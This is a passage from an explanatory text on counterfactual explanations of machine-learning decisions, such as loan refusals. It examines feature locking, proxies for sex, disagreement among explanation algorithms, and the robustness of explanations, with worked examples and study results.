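Suppose sex is the only feature the lender locks. The applicant's explanation changes from "male instead of female" to a raise of 12 thousand, which is equally true. But this procedure can't produce an explanation that mentions sex, however many points the model gives to men. Her explanation would stay the same if men got 2 points instead of 0.6, or none, because her own score never includes those points. She therefore can't tell from it whether the lender discriminates heavily or ignores sex.

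She could discover the difference by comparing her explanation with a man's, but applicants don't normally see each other's letters. A man with an income of 30 thousand and 2 years employed scores 2.5, so the lender would tell him to raise his income to 40 thousand. The lender tells her, with the same years employed, to raise hers to 52 thousand.

Locking gender makes sense when the explanation is meant as advice, since telling a woman to become a man wouldn't help her. Some researchers also see it as a matter of fairness. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports a definition under which a counterfactual is fair if it doesn't refer to protected features. With gender locked, the lender's explanation meets that definition, even though the lender's model gives women lower scores.

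Preventing age from changing makes counterfactual explanations more usable as advice, but it also removes evidence that is useful for scrutinizing the model. When age was allowed to change, many of the counterfactuals that Karimi and colleagues found would have required people to become younger. Nobody can follow that advice, but the researchers took it as a sign that the model's predictions depended strongly on age, and suggested that such results could help people check a model for fairness.

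### Advice or understanding

In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue against the "recourse-first" view that explanations people can act on are ethically preferable to others. They defend an "understanding-first" view, which gives priority to explaining why the model decided as it did. Their example is a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. In one counterfactual, the applicant is five to ten years younger and gets the loan; in another, they get it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. The second gives the applicant a possible plan but hides the most influential feature, age.

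A serious argument for the recourse-first view is that people plan their lives over years, and knowing how to reverse a refusal gives them some control over what happens next. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this, but reply that knowing which options are closed also helps people plan.

Their main objection is that actionable explanations shift responsibility from the institution to the person. They imagine a landlord who used flammable materials in breach of fire regulations. After a fire, the landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that it would not have spread if they had kept fountains along their walls instead of furniture and books. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but it is absurd as an explanation of the fire. Similarly, telling a rejected applicant to pay off debt treats the refusal as the applicant's problem and assumes the model is fair.

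Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also worry about what counts as actionable. A debt of $50,000 takes years to repay, and a further degree is easier to get for someone with money and free time. Someone has to decide which changes are reasonable to ask for, and each decision gives the provider another chance to search until it finds an explanation it likes. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until the result is statistically significant.

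Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's alternative is less developed. They say an understanding-first explanation should identify the core reasons for a decision, but they offer no method for finding these reasons and concede that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. Even a good method might not help the refused woman. Going by her SHAP scores, an explanation limited to the largest contribution would name income and omit sex, which had a smaller influence but is the one she could complain about. They list providing grounds for contesting a decision as a separate aim of explanation, but their chapter concentrates on the other two aims, understanding and recourse.

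They propose that providers always give an explanation aimed at understanding. Where the actionable explanation differs from it, providers would give both and call the actionable one a recommendation. They also want developers of explanation methods to register their assumptions in advance and keep to them.

This would be an improvement, but whether it solves the problem depends on how the lender computes the second explanation. If the lender only allows sex to change and searches for the nearest counterfactual, the result will again be a change in income when income is measured in large enough units, and the applicant will get the same explanation twice. For scrutiny, it is better to test directly whether the decision would change if only her sex were different. This test needs no distance measure, and it shows that her decision would change.

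The test doesn't work for everyone. A woman with an income of 30 thousand and 2 years employed scores 1.9, and a man with the same record scores 2.5. The lender would refuse both, so the test finds nothing, even though the model treats her just as badly. No number of explanations for one person can show how a model treats women in general. The lender also produces both explanations, and whether the law requires it to provide the second is a separate question.

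### Proxies

A lender might respond by deleting sex from its data and retraining the model. Suppose the new model instead gives 0.6 points to applicants who have never taken a career break, and far more women than men have taken one. Career breaks are now a proxy for sex because they carry some of the same information. If the refused applicant has taken one, she still scores 2.4, and an unconstrained search may provide a useful clue by showing that she would have been approved without the break. But nobody can undo a career break, so software that looks for actionable changes would lock this feature too.

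Ustun and colleagues found signs of such effects in German credit data on 1,000 people. They left gender out of the model, then compared men and women with the same real outcome and similar predicted risk. It could still be harder for one sex than the other to obtain a favourable decision.

*PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) uses counterfactuals to test systematically for both kinds of dependence. It deliberately ignores whether a change is actionable or plausible. If every man in a data set is tall and every woman short, a plausibility rule would exclude the counterfactual in which a woman gets the job by being taller, which the test needs to find.

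For direct dependence, which they call explicit bias, they change only the sensitive feature and check whether an unfavourable decision becomes favourable. For dependence through proxies, or implicit bias, they remove the sensitive feature, retrain the model and change every other feature one at a time. They try the decile values of numerical features and up to ten common values of categorical ones. For each feature j they then calculate

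PreCoF(j) = share of refused people in the protected group whose decision flips when j changes − the same share in the other group

If a change in height would get every refused woman hired but only 10% of refused men, height scores 90%.

The paper's toy example has five boys and five girls, and a model that predicts failure for anyone who attends the second school or has a low IQ score. The model predicts that four girls and three boys will fail. Changing the school would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Hobby has the strongest correlation with sex, but it scores zero because the test is meant to find proxies that affect decisions, and the model doesn't use hobby. A plain search for correlated features would have flagged hobby instead of school.

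Goethals and colleagues applied the test to random forests trained on five data sets.

| Data and favourable prediction | Sensitive feature | Predictions that changing only this feature made favourable | Top feature after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, high income | Sex | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, no reoffending | Foreign status | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group |
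| Communities, low violent crime | Race | None | Share of children with never-married parents |
| School pupils, above-average grade | Sex | 3 boys, no girls | School |
| Law students, passing the bar | Race | 45 non-white, 3 white | Law school entrance exam score |

Deleting the sensitive feature can widen the gap between groups, as it did in the school data. With sex in the model, the share of pupils with a favourable prediction was 4.3 percentage points lower for girls than for boys, although girls had better grades on average. Without it, the gap grew to 11.5 points. This happened because girls more often attended the school with lower average grades, and the model could no longer adjust for girls doing better than boys within each school.

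Removing the top proxy as well had mixed effects. In the Catalan data, the gap between locals and foreigners fell from 17.5 points to 1 once the researchers removed both foreign status and national group, while accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%. In the census data, removing sex and marital status left the gap almost unchanged at about 17 points. The census data also includes relationship status, which has "husband" as one of its values, so the model could still easily identify many of the men.

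The Catalan result rests on only 28 foreigners with an unfavourable prediction. The test also changes one feature at a time, so it misses people who would need two changes. In US data on reoffending, every feature scored higher for people who were not African-American, because those of them with unfavourable predictions were closer to the decision boundary and a single change was more often enough. A low score therefore doesn't rule out unfairness, and even a high score may reflect a legitimate reason for a decision. Height, for example, may matter when the decision is about a firefighter but hardly when it is about a chief executive.

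PreCoF leaves the provider fewer settings to exploit, because it tries every feature instead of returning the first counterfactual it finds. In a later paper, *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders argue that independent auditors should run such tests, since a model's owner has reasons to overlook the results. The auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, even if the model does not use that information.

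### Changing the model instead

A lock on the explanation leaves the model's dependence on sex in place. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, try to reduce the dependence itself. Their method generates counterfactuals while the model is still learning, with the locks already in force, and adjusts the model so that its counterfactuals look more like real people. In simplified form, training minimises

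prediction error + λ₁ · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ₂ · error on slightly altered records

Here s is the model's score for the desired outcome, x′ is a generated counterfactual and x⁺ is a real person who had that outcome. The second term penalises the model for scoring the counterfactual above the real person. The third makes it harder for tiny changes in the input to cause wrong predictions, and another term keeps the scores from growing too large.

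The method applies the locks in the second term. Suppose age is locked, the counterfactual describes a 25-year-old and the real borrower is 50. Before comparing them, the method sets the borrower's age to 25 as well. This keeps the age difference out of the penalty and pushes the model to separate good applications from bad ones by the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a weighted-sum model relatively less sensitive to the locked feature, but their proof assumes, among other things, that features are uncorrelated among people with the same outcome. That is unlikely when one feature is a proxy for another.

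The researchers tested the method with neural networks on nine data sets, four of them artificial, and compared it with ordinary training. In the four real data sets on people and housing, they locked age. Across all nine, the average distance to a valid counterfactual under the locks fell by 18.5%. The distance fell by 66% in one credit data set, Give Me Some Credit, but rose by 18% in another on credit card defaults and by 35% for images of handwritten digits. The researchers think that in the two cases where it rose, the demand for more plausible counterfactuals outweighed the benefit of the locks.

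A second measure estimated how much the locked features contributed to predictions. It improved in most data sets, but in the two credit data sets it moved in the opposite direction to the distance to the counterfactuals. For credit card defaults, the contribution of age fell from 0.20 to zero, although counterfactuals became more distant. In Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71, although counterfactuals became much closer. Closer counterfactuals are therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using a locked feature. The search also failed more often after counterfactual training. With features locked, the average share of valid counterfactuals fell from 89% to 83%, and in the census data from 99% to 70%. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals.

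They warn that proxies can undermine the protection. If the lender protects sex but not career breaks, the model can recover much of the information it lost. They also warn that an owner could misuse the method by steering explanations towards features that some groups find harder to change, such as education or type of employment. The owner still chooses the constraints, which with this method affect who gets the loan as well as what the refusal letter says.

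## How much do the algorithms disagree, and how is that measured?

Changing a unit, a reference record or a lock changed the explanation the refused applicant received. But an invented model with three features can't show how often real methods name different features. To measure this, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, ran ten counterfactual algorithms on the same decisions. They found that someone free to choose among the ten could keep almost any single feature out of an explanation. The methods disagree a great deal, but part of this result comes from how the researchers counted disagreement.

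### Exclusion, span and disagreement

Brughmans and colleagues treat a feature as part of an explanation if its value changes at all. Let F be the set of all features, and let E₁ to Eₙ be the sets of features that n methods name for one decision. The first two measures are

exclusion = |(F ∖ E₁) ∪ … ∪ (F ∖ Eₙ)| / |F|

span = |E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |F|

Exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and span is the share that at least one explanation includes. If a provider can pick any of the methods, exclusion is the share of features it could keep out of a refusal letter, and span is the share it could put in. The researchers calculate both for each person and then average the results across people.

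A third measure, feature disagreement, compares two methods a and b:

disagreement of a with b = |E_a ∖ E_b| / |E_a|

This is the share of the features named by a that b doesn't name.

Suppose the lender has three methods. The first measures income in units of 10 thousand, and its explanation names sex. The second uses units of 15 thousand, and its explanation names income. The third holds sex fixed and adds up squared changes, and its explanation names income and years employed. Each of the three features is missing from at least one explanation, so exclusion is 100%, and each appears in at least one, so span is also 100%.

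| Share of these features… | …missing from {sex} | …missing from {income} | …missing from {income, years} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {sex} | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| {income} | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| {income, years} | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The result can depend on which explanation is read first. Someone who starts with the explanation that names only income would learn about years employed from the longer one, but reading them in the opposite order adds no new feature. Jaccard similarity, a more common measure, divides the number of shared features by the number that either explanation names. It would give 50% in both directions and so would not show this difference.

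If the lender drops the method whose explanations include sex, exclusion and span both fall to 67%. All the remaining explanations include income, and none include sex.

Even with an exclusion of 100% and all three methods available, the lender can choose an explanation that omits sex or one that omits income, but not one that omits both. To hide a sensitive feature and its proxies, a provider needs a single explanation that omits all of them, and exclusion doesn't measure whether one exists.

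### Ten algorithms on 40 data sets

Brughmans and colleagues took 40 data sets from a public collection, with between 5 and 168 features each. On each data set, they trained a random forest and a neural network, drew 200 test cases, and used 12 methods to explain each model's decision in each case, for a total of 40 × 2 × 200 × 12 = 192,000 explanations.

The ten methods that produce counterfactuals are DiCE, CFproto, GeCo, SEDC, the What-If Tool, CBR (which starts from similar past cases) and four versions of NICE. One version of NICE uses the neighbour's whole record, and the other three copy only some of its values, to favour plausibility, proximity or sparsity. For comparison, the researchers added SHAP and Anchors. They took the seven most important features from SHAP. Anchors looks for an if-then rule that almost always settles the prediction, whatever the values of the other features.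 Such a rule might be that the model refuses anyone over 35 with a monthly income below $5,000.

The researchers split the counterfactual methods into two groups. DiCE, SEDC and the proximity and sparsity versions of NICE look only for changes that are small or involve few features. The other six also aim for plausibility. These are the averages over all data sets.

| Methods available | Exclusion | Span, random forests | Span, neural networks |
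|---|---|---|---|
| Four that seek only proximity or sparsity | 97.0–97.8% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Six that also seek plausibility | 98.4–98.6% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| All ten | 99.6% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| All ten, SHAP and Anchors | 99.8–99.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

A provider can therefore keep a feature out of an explanation more easily than it can get one in. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, span was about 60%, so a provider with access to all ten methods could have named any of about 12 features to a typical applicant.

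The collection includes the German credit data twice under different names, and the two copies had spans of 59.4% and 60.2% for random forests. The similarity of these results suggests that the averages are fairly stable. Data on diabetes and on chess endgames also appear twice, so the study has fewer than 40 independent data sets. Many of the others, such as those on mushrooms, tic-tac-toe and logic puzzles, have nothing to do with decisions about people.

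The type of classifier made very little difference. Data sets with a high span for random forests also had a high span for neural networks, with a correlation above 99%. But models that offer an equally wide choice of explanations may not offer the same ones. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data, for whom two models had reached the same decision. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of many decision trees also worked for a logistic regression. In data on breast cancer, they found many counterfactuals that changed a single feature for a linear model, but none for a random forest with a similarly low error rate.

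Span varied far more between data sets, from about 20% to 100%. Brughmans and colleagues found that it correlated only weakly with the number of features and with how well the model predicted, and concluded that the variation seemed random. But in their figures, span was higher on average for data sets with only numerical features than for those with only categorical features. It averaged about 91% for both classifiers across the ten numerical data sets, compared with 42% for random forests and 45% for neural networks across the 14 categorical ones.

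The rule for counting changes probably explains much of this, because it counts a feature as named even if its value changes only slightly. A method that copies another person's record will change nearly every numerical feature at least slightly, since two people often have the same occupation but rarely have exactly the same blood pressure.

### Longer explanations have a larger span

Span was 20 percentage points higher in the plausibility group than in the proximity group for random forests, and 24 points higher for neural networks. Brughmans and colleagues attribute this difference to the length of the explanations. For random forests, the methods in the plausibility group changed between 33% and 74% of features on average, compared with between 16% and 40% for those in the proximity group.

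A high span doesn't have to come from disagreement between methods. The span of a single method is the share of features it changes. For random forests, the version of NICE that uses the neighbour's whole record changed 44% of features, which is a larger span than that of all four proximity methods together. The plausibility group also has six methods while the proximity group has four, and adding a method can never reduce span or exclusion.

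When two methods are compared directly, the measured disagreement can depend on which one we start from. The sparsity version of NICE never named a feature that the whole-record version left out, because it copies only some of the values that the whole-record version copies. In the opposite direction, disagreement was 52% for random forests and 56% for neural networks.

The What-If Tool and the whole-record version of NICE hardly disagreed, with 3% to 5% in either direction. Both look for the nearest person with the other decision, and the researchers ran both with NICE's code. The two runs differed only in how they scaled numerical features and whether they skipped neighbours the model had misclassified. Five of the ten methods ran on this code, so the ten are less varied than they appear.

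GeCo disagreed most with the other methods. For random forests, another method's explanation left out an average of 65% of the features that GeCo named. The paper gives 59% because its average includes GeCo's zero disagreement with itself. When GeCo found an explanation, it named 74% of all features, although it is designed partly to keep explanations short. Brughmans and colleagues used the version of GeCo in the DiCE package instead of the original, so their result may reflect that version more than the algorithm.

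### One woman in the census data

Brughmans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 26-year-old widow in the US census data, for whom a model predicted an income below $50,000. One of the data's 14 features is a survey weight, which is the number of people her record represents rather than a fact about her.

| Method | Features changed |
|---|---|
| CFproto | Type of employer, relationship, sex, age, survey weight, education, years of education, occupation, working hours, native country |
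| What-If Tool | Marital status, relationship, race, age, survey weight, occupation, native country |
| SEDC | Marital status, relationship, sex, age, education, years of education |
| NICE, whole record or plausibility | Race, age, survey weight, capital gains, working hours, native country |
| GeCo | Marital status, race, age, survey weight, native country |
| DiCE | Age, capital gains |
| NICE, proximity or sparsity | Capital gains |
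| CBR | No explanation found |

CFproto changes ten features and the What-If Tool changes seven, five of which are the same. Together they change 12 of the 14 features, so span is 85.7%, as the paper states. Exclusion should be 9 out of 14, or 64.3%, because all but the five shared features can be avoided by choosing one of the two methods. The paper gives 57.1%, which contradicts its statement that the two methods share 35.7% of the features. This looks like a slip in a worked example, and it doesn't affect the averages over all data sets.

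With all the methods available, exclusion is 100%. CFproto and the sparsity version of NICE are enough to reach this, because they have no feature in common. Span is 92.9%, because capital losses are the only feature that never appears.

Her case also shows that span counts changes that aren't needed to flip the decision. The sparsity version of NICE raises her capital gains to $8,614, which is enough to flip it. The whole-record version makes the same change and five unnecessary ones, to her race, age, survey weight, working hours and native country. A provider that wanted to name race could point to this explanation, though it would work just as well without race.

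GeCo changes her survey weight from 195,693 to 195,695. This counts as much as CFproto changing her education from primary school to a doctorate.

Two methods can also count as agreeing when they suggest opposite changes. DiCE raises her age to 50 and GeCo lowers it to 17, but this counts as agreement because both change age. Conversely, education and years of education record nearly the same fact, but if one method changed only the first and another only the second, their measured disagreement would be 100%.

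### Why exclusion is nearly always high

A feature escapes exclusion only if every explanation names it, so we can also write

exclusion = 1 − |E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |F|

The explanations can't have more features in common than the shortest of them contains. Exclusion is therefore at least 1 minus the share of features in the shortest explanation, even if the methods agree as much as possible.

Suppose the lender's data has 30 features instead of three, and the model ignores the 27 new ones. If ten methods all produce the explanation that a man would have got the loan, they agree completely, but exclusion is 29/30, or 96.7%. If each method changes a different feature, exclusion is 100%, so complete agreement and complete disagreement differ by only 3.3 percentage points.

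In the actual study, the sparsity version of NICE changed 15.7% of features on average for random forests and 13.9% for neural networks. So even if the methods had agreed completely, at least 84% to 86% of features would have been excluded. The observed figure was 99.6%, which means hardly any of the features in the shortest explanations appeared in all ten. The methods do disagree, but the test is very strict, because a feature is excluded if even one method omits it.

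Neither exclusion nor span depends on whether a feature matters to the model. Omitting one of the lender's 27 irrelevant features from an explanation hides nothing, but it raises exclusion as much as omitting sex would. Irrelevant features also lower span. Before the lender added them, span was 100%, because its original three methods together name all three relevant features. Span is now 10%, although the model, the explanations and the lender's opportunities to hide something have not changed.

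A high average exclusion figure from Brughmans and colleagues therefore shows that a provider could omit almost any feature, but not how often it could omit one that influenced the decision. They are right that omitting an influential feature is possible, as the loan and census examples illustrate.

### A hundred explanations from one method

A provider can choose among many explanations even with a single algorithm. Bordt and colleagues used only DiCE, with its random search, to explain a model trained on the German credit data. The model combined many decision trees and predicted credit risk correctly for 76% of test cases. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

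This number is not comparable with span, because a raise of 12 thousand and a raise of 13 thousand count as different explanations even though they name the same feature. The count can therefore be far larger than the number of features a provider could name, and it has no natural upper limit if features can take any numerical value. Since the random search ignores distance, some of the 100 explanations may also involve much larger changes than necessary.

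The result still shows that the provider has freedom to choose even within a single method, since one method with one set of aims already produces more explanations than anyone would want to read. Bordt and colleagues stress that the method gives no principled way to choose among them.

### Do feature-importance methods agree more?

Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactual methods may disagree more than methods that score the importance of every feature. Their main comparison is with *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which examined LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on the slope of the model's output. One of that paper's measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. According to Brughmans and colleagues, it was between 79.1% and 100% for the top five features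 and always 100% for the top seven.

The agreement figure for the top seven features is uninformative because it comes from COMPAS, a data set on the predicted risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, which has only seven features. Any two lists of the top seven must contain all of them, so agreement is 100% by definition, as Krishna and colleagues note in their appendix.

Even for the top five features, much of the agreement could arise by chance. Two lists of five features out of seven always share at least three, or 60%. Two random lists would share 5 × 5/7 ≈ 3.6 on average, or 71%, so the lowest observed agreement, 79.1%, is only slightly better than chance.

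Results on other data varied widely. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the German credit data than on COMPAS. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed on 95% of the most important regions, but the pixel rankings from two of the slope-based methods had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none. Feature-importance methods therefore have no single level of disagreement that we could compare counterfactuals to.

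The two studies also appear to differ on whether the type of model affects disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression, and suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. Brughmans and colleagues found that the choice of classifier had almost no effect, but the two they compared, a neural network and a random forest, are both complex. Their study therefore doesn't show whether counterfactual methods would agree more about a simple model.

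Measured disagreement with SHAP can be high simply because SHAP contributes more features than a counterfactual changes. A typical counterfactual method left out 72% of the features that SHAP ranked highly for random forests, and 62% for neural networks. Brughmans and colleagues take such figures as evidence that different kinds of explanation disagree more than counterfactuals do among themselves. But if SHAP contributes seven features and a counterfactual changes one, disagreement is at least 86% (6/7), even when the counterfactual changes the feature that SHAP ranks first.

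The figures also don't fit the description of the method. One of the logic puzzles has nine features, so seven features from SHAP alone would give a span of 78%, but the reported span of all 12 methods for that puzzle is only 54% for random forests. SHAP must have contributed fewer than seven features there, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Practitioners have a similar problem with both kinds of method. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen feature-importance methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that scores could not be compared between methods, and they counted it as disagreement when methods differed in the top features, in the order of those features, or in whether a feature counted for or against the decision. In a separate survey, 14 participants had met such disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such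 as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. The other two suggested measures such as fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour.

Valid counterfactuals can disagree even though each is true of the lender's model, so fidelity to the model can't determine which one to give a refused applicant. That choice depends on what the explanation is for. In contrast, if SHAP and LIME disagree about whether a past bankruptcy helped or hurt the applicant, at least one of them may be misleading.

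### Measurements from 2026

More recent studies mostly compare the quality of explanations, not the features they name. Hinns and colleagues used DiCE's random search to explain a random forest's decisions for 500 people in the US census data. They repeated this with 50 random seeds for the model and 50 for the search (a seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices). Changing the search's seed affected the average number of changed features more than changing the model's seed did. Switching to another DiCE method made a bigger difference than rerunning the random search.

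This fits the finding by Brughmans and colleagues that the explanation method matters more than the classifier. But averages of sparsity, proximity or plausibility can hide disagreement about which features to change. If one method always changes only income and another always changes only occupation, both change one feature per person and get the same sparsity score.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods can produce counterfactuals that change different features. He adds that researchers who introduce a new method usually show that it does better on the criteria they selected, although many of the criteria conflict. Furman and colleagues complain that earlier studies used different models, measures, and training and test splits, so their benchmark tests all methods in the same way. This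 makes it easier to tell which method finds the closest or most plausible counterfactual, but two methods can score equally well and still give an applicant different reasons.

### What a better measure would take into account

A more informative measure would first discard explanations that include unnecessary features. An explanation is irreducible if it stops working when any one of its changes is undone. The census explanation that adds race and four other features to a sufficient change in capital gains fails this test. So does GeCo's two-point change in the survey weight, unless the explanation doesn't work without that tiny change. Irreducible explanations cannot include a feature that the model ignores, because undoing a change to that feature has no effect.

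The measure should also reflect how good the remaining explanations are. If we measure changes in units of 10 thousand and 2 years and add them up, the three explanations for the refused applicant have the following distances.

| Explanation | Distance | Excess over the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Male instead of female | 1.00 | – |
| Raise of 12 thousand | 1.20 | 20% |
| Raise of 7.3 thousand and 1.2 more years | 1.32 | 32% |

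If we accept only explanations within 10% of the shortest distance, the lender has to name sex. At 25% it can name income instead, and at 35% it can name any of the three features. Reporting exclusion and span at several margins would show how much quality a provider must give up to avoid naming a feature. We would still have to repeat the calculation with other units.

Stefanowski describes a filter that doesn't need a margin. It removes an explanation if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the explanations in the table above are judged by proximity and sparsity, only the one that names sex remains, since it is the closest and no other is shorter. But the result depends on the criteria, and the usual ones may be poor guides to what people value. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues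 (2026) asked participants to rate counterfactuals for three data sets and compared the ratings with a broad set of standard measures. The measures failed to capture aspects of quality that were important to the participants.

We can also correct for length by dividing the number of shared features by the number in the shorter explanation. The explanations {income} and {income, years} then agree 100%, because the longer one contains the shorter one, and {sex} agrees 0% with either. Unlike exclusion, this score doesn't change when the lender adds irrelevant columns. For longer explanations, we would also have to subtract the overlap expected by chance, as the case of five features out of seven shows. For numerical features, we would have to check that both methods recommend a change in the same direction.

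When checking for hidden discrimination, the most important condition is whether the omitted feature mattered for this person. We could take everyone who has at least one irreducible explanation that includes sex, and count how many of them have an equally good explanation without it that a provider could find. The refused applicant belongs in this group because changing her sex is enough to get her the loan. So does the woman with an income of 30 thousand and 2 years employed. Neither changing her sex nor raising her income by 10 thousand would be enough on its own, but the two changes together would get her the loan by taking her to exactly 3.

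The computing time this measure needs grows quickly with the number of features. Three features give only seven combinations to check, but the 20 features of the German credit data give more than a million, each with many possible values. Heuristics can search only some of these, so failing to find an irreducible explanation that includes sex would not prove that none exists.

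## Does the explanation stay the same after a rerun or a small change in the input?

Different methods often name different features for the same person, but even a single method's explanation can change when the method is rerun or the input changes slightly, and its advice can fail if the person doesn't follow it exactly. These three problems are separate, and each needs its own test. Below, CF(x) is the counterfactual a method returns for a person with data x.

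| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Consistency across reruns | CF(x) in run 1 = CF(x) in run 2 |
| Robustness to input changes | If x and x̃ are close, CF(x) and CF(x̃) are close |
| Robustness to inexact execution | The model still approves CF(x) + w for every slip w up to a given size |

A method can pass the first test and fail the other two. All three tests hold the model fixed. Most research on robustness instead concerns changes to the model, according to *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026).

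### Running the same method twice

Reruns differ mainly because many methods use random numbers. In the loan example, two runs of the simplified random search would select the same feature only about 35% of the time. If the lender fixes the random seed, the answer is the same every time but no less arbitrary, because another seed might have selected a different feature.

Gradient descent also starts from random values. With sex held fixed, the loan model has a single best answer, and the search reaches it from any starting point. But a neural network can have many local minima, which are answers that no small adjustment improves.

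Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, ran ten algorithms twice on neural networks trained on 22 data sets and checked whether both runs returned the same counterfactual. Six algorithms, including DiCE and SEDC, always did. MACE did in all but one case, and Growing Spheres, which samples points at increasing distances from the person, did 99% of the time. ALIBIC, a gradient method that they tested in two versions, was less consistent.

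| Version of ALIBIC | Numerical data | Categorical data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the network's own slopes | 92% | 52% | 24% |
| Estimates the slopes | 18% | 68% | 30% |

Data about people are usually mixed, and there both versions gave a different answer on the second run in most cases.

The perfect scores may overstate how consistent some of the algorithms are. Mazzine and Martens note that the four inconsistent algorithms were the ones that offered no way to set a seed, so some of the other six may have been consistent only because they reused one. Hinns and colleagues got different results when they changed the seed of DiCE's random search. The test also counts even the smallest difference in a value as a failure, so it would be more informative to vary the seed and record how often the named features change. Auditors also can't expect to reproduce an explanation without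 knowing the seed used to generate it.

Exact methods avoid random draws and local minima, and are becoming more practical. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that leading solvers for one major class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. Large problems remain difficult, and even a perfect solver can't prevent ties, the third cause of instability.

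### Three women with almost the same income

Suppose the lender allows any feature to change, measures changes in income in units of 11.5 thousand and changes in employment in units of 2 years, and adds them up. Three women apply, each with 2 years of employment.

| Her income | Nearest counterfactual | Distance | Distance of a raise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 thousand | Male, with 1 thousand more income | 1.09 | 1.13 |
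| 40 thousand | Male | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 41 thousand | Raise of 11 thousand | 0.96 | 0.96 |

An exact search gives the three women different explanations. Being male would be just enough for the woman on 40 thousand, while the woman on 39 thousand would need slightly more than that. For the woman on 41 thousand, a raise is the smaller change. When two options are nearly tied, even a tiny change in the income unit is enough to switch the explanation. The woman on 40 thousand gets an explanation based on her sex if the unit is 11.9 thousand, but one based on her income if it is 12.1 thousand.

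Many researchers would call this unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes individual fairness as the requirement that similar individuals receive similar counterfactual explanations. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, treat robustness to input changes as a measure of this kind of fairness. They add random noise to a person's data and calculate

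instability(x) = average of d(CF(x), CF(x̃)) over random x̃ near x

For a weighted-sum classifier, they prove that this instability equals the number of features minus 1 if the noise in each feature is independent with a variance of 1 and d is the squared straight-line distance. They call this a "curse of dimensionality" because each added feature increases the instability.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the same noise moves the person slightly more than it moves the counterfactual. Her average squared movement equals the number of features. The recommended change, CF(x) − x, varies even less. It always points straight at the boundary, and the average squared difference between the old and new recommendations is 1, however many features there are. A measure of how far the counterfactual moves can therefore rise with the number of features while the advice stays much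 the same.

Artelt and colleagues also compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which had to lie where the training data were dense. The plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine combinations of three types of classifier and three datasets (wine, breast cancer and handwritten digits). The difference was large for wine, where the median movement under a decision tree fell from 9.25 to 2.42, but small for breast cancer, where it fell from 24.05 to 23.11. Plausibility seems to help, but the measure is somewhat biased towards it, because a method that sent every applicant to the same typical profile would have an instability of zero even if each applicant had to change different things to get there.

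### An impossibility theorem

If a method gives each person a single explanation that shows them a way to get the outcome they want, then for some models a small change in the input can change the explanation abruptly. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for explanations that are lists of numbers, one per feature.

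- **Recourse sensitivity.** If some change within the person's reach would achieve their goal, the explanation points in the direction of such a change.
- **Continuity.** The explanation doesn't jump when the person's data change slightly.

The theorem is that, for any limit on how far people can move, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. For example, suppose a lender offers a subsidised loan to anyone earning 30 thousand or less, an ordinary loan to anyone earning 50 thousand or more, and nothing to people in between. Applicants can change their income by at most 12 thousand. Useful advice must tell someone earning 35 thousand to lower their income and someone earning 45 thousand to raise it. If the advice changes continuously with income, it must be "change nothing" at some income between 38 and 42 thousand. But an applicant with that income could get a loan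 by either raising or lowering it, so the advice fails someone it could have helped.

The theorem covers every method that gives each person one such list of numbers, including LIME, SHAP and slope-based scores. It also covers counterfactual explanations if we read them as the change x′ − x. It holds whether people can change every feature, change only a certain number of them, or move only in certain directions. The goal can be any that depends solely on the model's output before and after the change, as long as it is neither impossible nor already met. Fokkema and colleagues measure reach by straight-line distance. Their proof also requires a line of possible values longer than the person's reach, so it doesn't apply to data made up entirely of categories.

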